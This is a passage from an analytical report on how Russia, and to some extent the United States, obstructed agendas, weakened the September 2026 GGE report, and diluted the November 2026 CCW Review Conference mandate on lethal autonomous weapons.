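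Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, replied that this amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. That description is accurate, because a president can reject a point of order, whereas under Russia's terms a complaint from one delegation would have been enough to stop the speaker. It would also have silenced every observer still waiting to speak, so the Red Cross could have lost its turn because of something the EU said. Germany and other EU members argued that the arrangement would "upend the powers" of the president. The United Kingdom objected to the late slot, which it said "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States and Panama also objected to the conditions.

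All 27 EU members are parties to the CCW and can speak for themselves. A defender of Russia could argue that this makes the EU a special case among observers, because its statement gives the same governments another turn. It is equally a reason to doubt the value of the restriction, because those governments could still condemn the war in their own names.

These disputes were probably aimed mainly at the EU and its statements about Ukraine. From 2024 to 2026 six successive conferences on mines and explosive remnants failed to hold a normal debate, and none could have adopted a rule on autonomous weapons. A state concerned only with blocking such a rule would have had little reason to disrupt them. The March 2022 objection also grew out of the war. Russia's opposition to new rules is still relevant, because it meant Russia did not have to weigh its quarrel with the EU against the lost negotiating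 time, as a government that wanted a treaty would have.

The dispute and the treaty proposal both came up at the Review Conference. Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda at the opening session on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold had warned before the conference that the dispute could delay substantive talks by a day or more, and in theory take up the whole week.

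Despite Monday's disruption, the talks on autonomous weapons continued off camera, and delegations were stating their positions by Tuesday. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and by Thursday evening the parties were disputing the proposal's text line by line, according to Løvold. On Friday the talks went into overtime, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) listed Russia among the states "dragging their feet". The talks ended on Saturday morning with a weaker mandate. An undisturbed Monday would have given the majority more time but probably would not have changed the result, since the Russian head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

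The rest of the conference's work suffered more. A Review Conference is supposed to examine how the convention and each of its protocols are working, but the parties did not complete this review. The preparatory meeting had planned two main committees, with autonomous weapons assigned to the second. Because the agenda was blocked, its items were not formally opened, and the dispute over the mandate took up the final days. Preparation had also failed the week before, when the conference on explosive remnants was due to discuss the Review Conference under item 11 of its agenda but never adopted that agenda.

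States worried about incendiary weapons had particular reason to regret this. Russia had blocked a separate agenda item on these weapons at the previous Review Conference, in 2021, and the annual meetings no longer included time for the protocol that restricts them.

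## How reports and mandates were weakened to win Russia's consent

Russia has also let meetings run normally and then withheld its consent from the report, the timetable or the next mandate until other states changed the text. This draws less attention than blocking the agenda, because the talks take place and usually end in agreement. It also leaves less evidence, since delegates settle the final wording in private and outsiders have to compare drafts to see what changed.

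### No report in 2021, a short one in 2022

In 2020 and 2021 the GGE was supposed to clarify and develop the "normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons and give the Sixth Review Conference an agreed report. Russia, India and Cuba opposed the chair's draft. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the Group could not agree on a report, and the chair issued a summary instead. Such a summary carries only the chair's authority, so a government that wants to build on it cannot claim that the others accepted it.

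The three objectors probably wanted different things. Cuba favours a binding treaty, and in September 2026 it regretted that the GGE's latest text left out ethical considerations. Under consensus, an objection has the same effect whether a state finds a draft too strong or too weak.

The Review Conference of December 2021 therefore had no agreed text to work from. According to the United Nations (2022) report of the next session, the conference's mandate was to elaborate "possible measures", taking into account the example of the existing protocols. This did not commit the GGE to drafting any particular kind of document, so supporters could propose a treaty without opponents having to do more than consider it.

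In July 2022 the GGE adopted a report, but Russia's objections reduced its substance to a brief list of the proposals that states had submitted. Russia argued that the report could not cover informal discussions, though its own objection had made the March talks informal. Russia was right that informal talks produce no official record, but the parties can put anything they agree on into a report. The bare list does not show how much support each proposal had.

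Meeting time also needs consensus. Many states wanted the GGE to meet for 20 days the following year, but Russia insisted on 10, and the Group got 10. Consensus favours the state that wants the fewest days, because its number is the most that everyone will accept. The GGE then met for 10 days a year until its mandate ran out. When its final session opened on 31 August 2026, the chair told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States later said the Group had lacked time to agree on several topics.

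### The September 2026 report

The GGE's 2023 mandate was to produce elements of an instrument. From 2024 its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, collected them in a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opened with the reservation that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A party could therefore provisionally accept a paragraph and reopen it months later, on the last day of talks. UNODA (2026) lists two rolling texts, two draft reports and two sets of suggestions from the chair before the final report.

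In den Bosch circulated the first draft report in July 2026. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reviews it paragraph by paragraph, which provides a baseline. The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It required human judgement and control, with detailed practical measures, and testing in realistic conditions. It also required the weapons to function in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way.

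The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and on 31 August, 39 parties, including Brazil, France, Germany and Pakistan, also called it sufficient. The draft had already lost a provision the ICRC wanted. Earlier versions had limited the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That would have excluded targets such as a civilian bus that soldiers had used for a while and might since have given back.

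The revised draft of 3 September dropped a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. In den Bosch explained in open session that he had removed it because he could not find an acceptable verb (United Nations, 2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the paragraph's subject to possible future negotiations.

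Canada, France and South Korea said they could accept this draft as it stood. Switzerland warned that any further deletion could jeopardize the whole package. Russia called the draft "another step in the right direction" but wanted to fine-tune some points, which it did not name. The United States asked that the text describe legal principles accurately, and noted that the states present were parties to different treaties. That evening delegates discussed the paragraphs on human control in an informal session.

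*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions by the next day. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over six months and that Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. The United States had formally asked at least six countries for support on the draft. On Friday evening, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", which lets a meeting overrun while keeping its official date. The GGE adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is 4 September.

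After substantial late changes, the final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Armenia said the draft of 3 September still contained safeguards on reliability, so these were removed in the last day and a half. Brazil complained that the text was also too weak on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. The ban on those weapons was the prohibition the ICRC had most wanted to keep.

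Human Rights Watch also says that the text now covers only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. The narrowing may be less complete than that, because a week later Brazil and Robert in den Bosch both described human control as a way to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly wider.

### Which cuts were Russia's?

Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The public transcripts do not show which state sought which deletion, but they contain some clues. Russia had complained for years about the weight other governments gave to ethics, so it very likely wanted the reference to ethics removed. The United States said publicly that the Group needed more time on the review of modified weapons, which France listed among the elements missing from the report.

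It is less clear that Russia was behind the objections to treaty-like verbs such as "must". Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that "must" in the text reflected only the obligations each state already had. The United States, which has not joined the protocol either, had raised a similar concern. Russia is a party to it, so it had less reason to worry that the report would indirectly impose the protocol's rules.

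Russia also accepted the report's description of an autonomous weapon, which is based on its ability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. Russia had objected to definitions of this kind in 2018. According to a statement by In den Bosch, transcribed by the United Nations, the Group considered but did not adopt proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A weapon with an autonomous mode therefore falls under the description even if its makers intended it mainly for other uses.

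The description makes an exception for attacks on a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen, but not for attacks where people choose only a category, such as armoured vehicles, and leave the system to find targets within it. The report calls the whole description provisional, so Russia can still argue for a narrower one.

The report also kept human control and the division between weapons that states should prohibit and weapons they should regulate. Germany said that after "a few nights rest" it found the result "excellent". Austria said the result was well below expectations because a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report and hoped that the Review Conference would endorse it.

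### The night of 20–21 November

The report left the next mandate to the Review Conference. By then 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch. Seven of these governments, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, to end with a draft protocol (Løvold (2026), *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, then proposed a slower schedule on 23 October, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and the draft protocol due in 2028 (Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

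Russia had already indicated in September what it would accept. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate supported a new mandate for the GGE but said the Group "should remain a forum for discussions", according to the United Nations transcript.

The only detailed account of what followed is by Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The talks were closed, and he relied partly on what delegates told him. He describes the wording as changing in this order:

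| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
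| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but carry "the presumption of a protocol", then a mixed instrument without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The changes of Thursday and Friday afternoon concerned what the document would do. A protocol codifying the law would have written down rules that already exist, so it would have fitted the Russian and American view that existing law is enough. Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty with protocols attached.

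On Friday night, supporters of a treaty gave up its binding character in stages. The idea of mixing binding and non-binding provisions had already come up in September, when Switzerland said it wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining the two. The "presumption of a protocol" would have kept a treaty as the expected result, and once it disappeared the parties had no agreed default.

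At 2:00 the text no longer included a commitment to a treaty, but Russia still refused it. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second phrase would have committed the parties to a document that forbids something, whereas an "instrument" might only list good practices. The objection to it is still odd, because the full name of the CCW begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions" and Russia had just welcomed a report that contained both prohibitions and regulations.

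Other reporting confirms the beginning and end of this sequence. On Friday, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) named Russia as the obstacle, and Stanciuc wrote afterwards in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. The Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) includes the word "elaborate" and the year 2028, and reports no commitment to binding rules. Løvold is the only source for the intermediate texts and the times. He has an interest in making Russia and the United States look obstructive, but his account is more credible because it also shows his own side retreating.

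### What "elaborate an instrument" allows

The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. General Assembly resolution 74/247, which Russia sponsored in 2019, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee negotiated one. The GGE's new mandate, however, specifies only an instrument, which could become a binding protocol, a political declaration or a mixture of the two.

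Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States now have a veto over any move towards binding rules in the CCW. They would also have had one under the stronger mandate originally proposed, because adopting a protocol would still have required consensus. But to use it, Russia would have had to reject a finished treaty that it had agreed to negotiate. Now it can object much earlier, whenever a draft begins to resemble a treaty, and correctly say that the mandate does not commit the parties to one.

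### Who weakened the mandate

Løvold attributes the last two changes to Russia. Russia shares responsibility for the loss of a binding protocol with the United States, because the treaty's supporters made those concessions to win over both countries. In September the American delegate had asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, and had spoken of "the elaboration of an instrument". The final wording is closer to the delegate's statement than to anything the treaty's supporters had proposed.

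Britain, France and Germany did not want to fix the legal status in advance either. France told the preparatory meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate "a future instrument", but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument", and Britain of a way forward that could "command broad support". France and Germany had signed Brazil's joint statement in favour of negotiations, so they differed from Russia on whether to negotiate, but they did not insist, as Austria and Brazil did, that the result be a protocol.

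Several other governments also had reservations. India wanted more time to deliberate. Türkiye said the GGE's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Singapore also wanted binding rules eventually but thought a premature treaty without the main military powers would hardly be effective. AFP reported in September that Lex International had listed the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations.

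If Russia had accepted the 2:00 text, the parties would have had a mandate to negotiate but no decision on whether the result would be binding. It is unclear whether the United States would have agreed to that text, since it did not have to say once Russia refused.

Any supporter of a treaty could also have blocked the final text and left the conference without an agreement. In September Brazil had called a mere continuation of the GGE's deliberations "not an acceptable outcome", and Austria had said that another deliberative mandate would not solve anything. Panama proposed cutting the GGE to five days a year if it got a mandate like the old one. They let the text through, presumably because they preferred an instrument of uncertain status to the end of the only talks that include Russia and the United States.

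### Two readings of the result

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. There is some support for her view, because earlier mandates asked only for measures or elements, while the GGE now has to produce the instrument itself. It will start from a description of the weapons, which Russia and the United States have both accepted.

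The result falls far short of what most parties wanted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. In August, the ICRC had urged the parties to negotiate a legally binding instrument in 2027. The conference did not agree to hold negotiations or to make any instrument legally binding. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

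Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The length of the adopted mandate is a weaker ground for complaint than its lack of a requirement to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Schialer's proposal, which a clear majority backed, also ran to 2028 but included that requirement.
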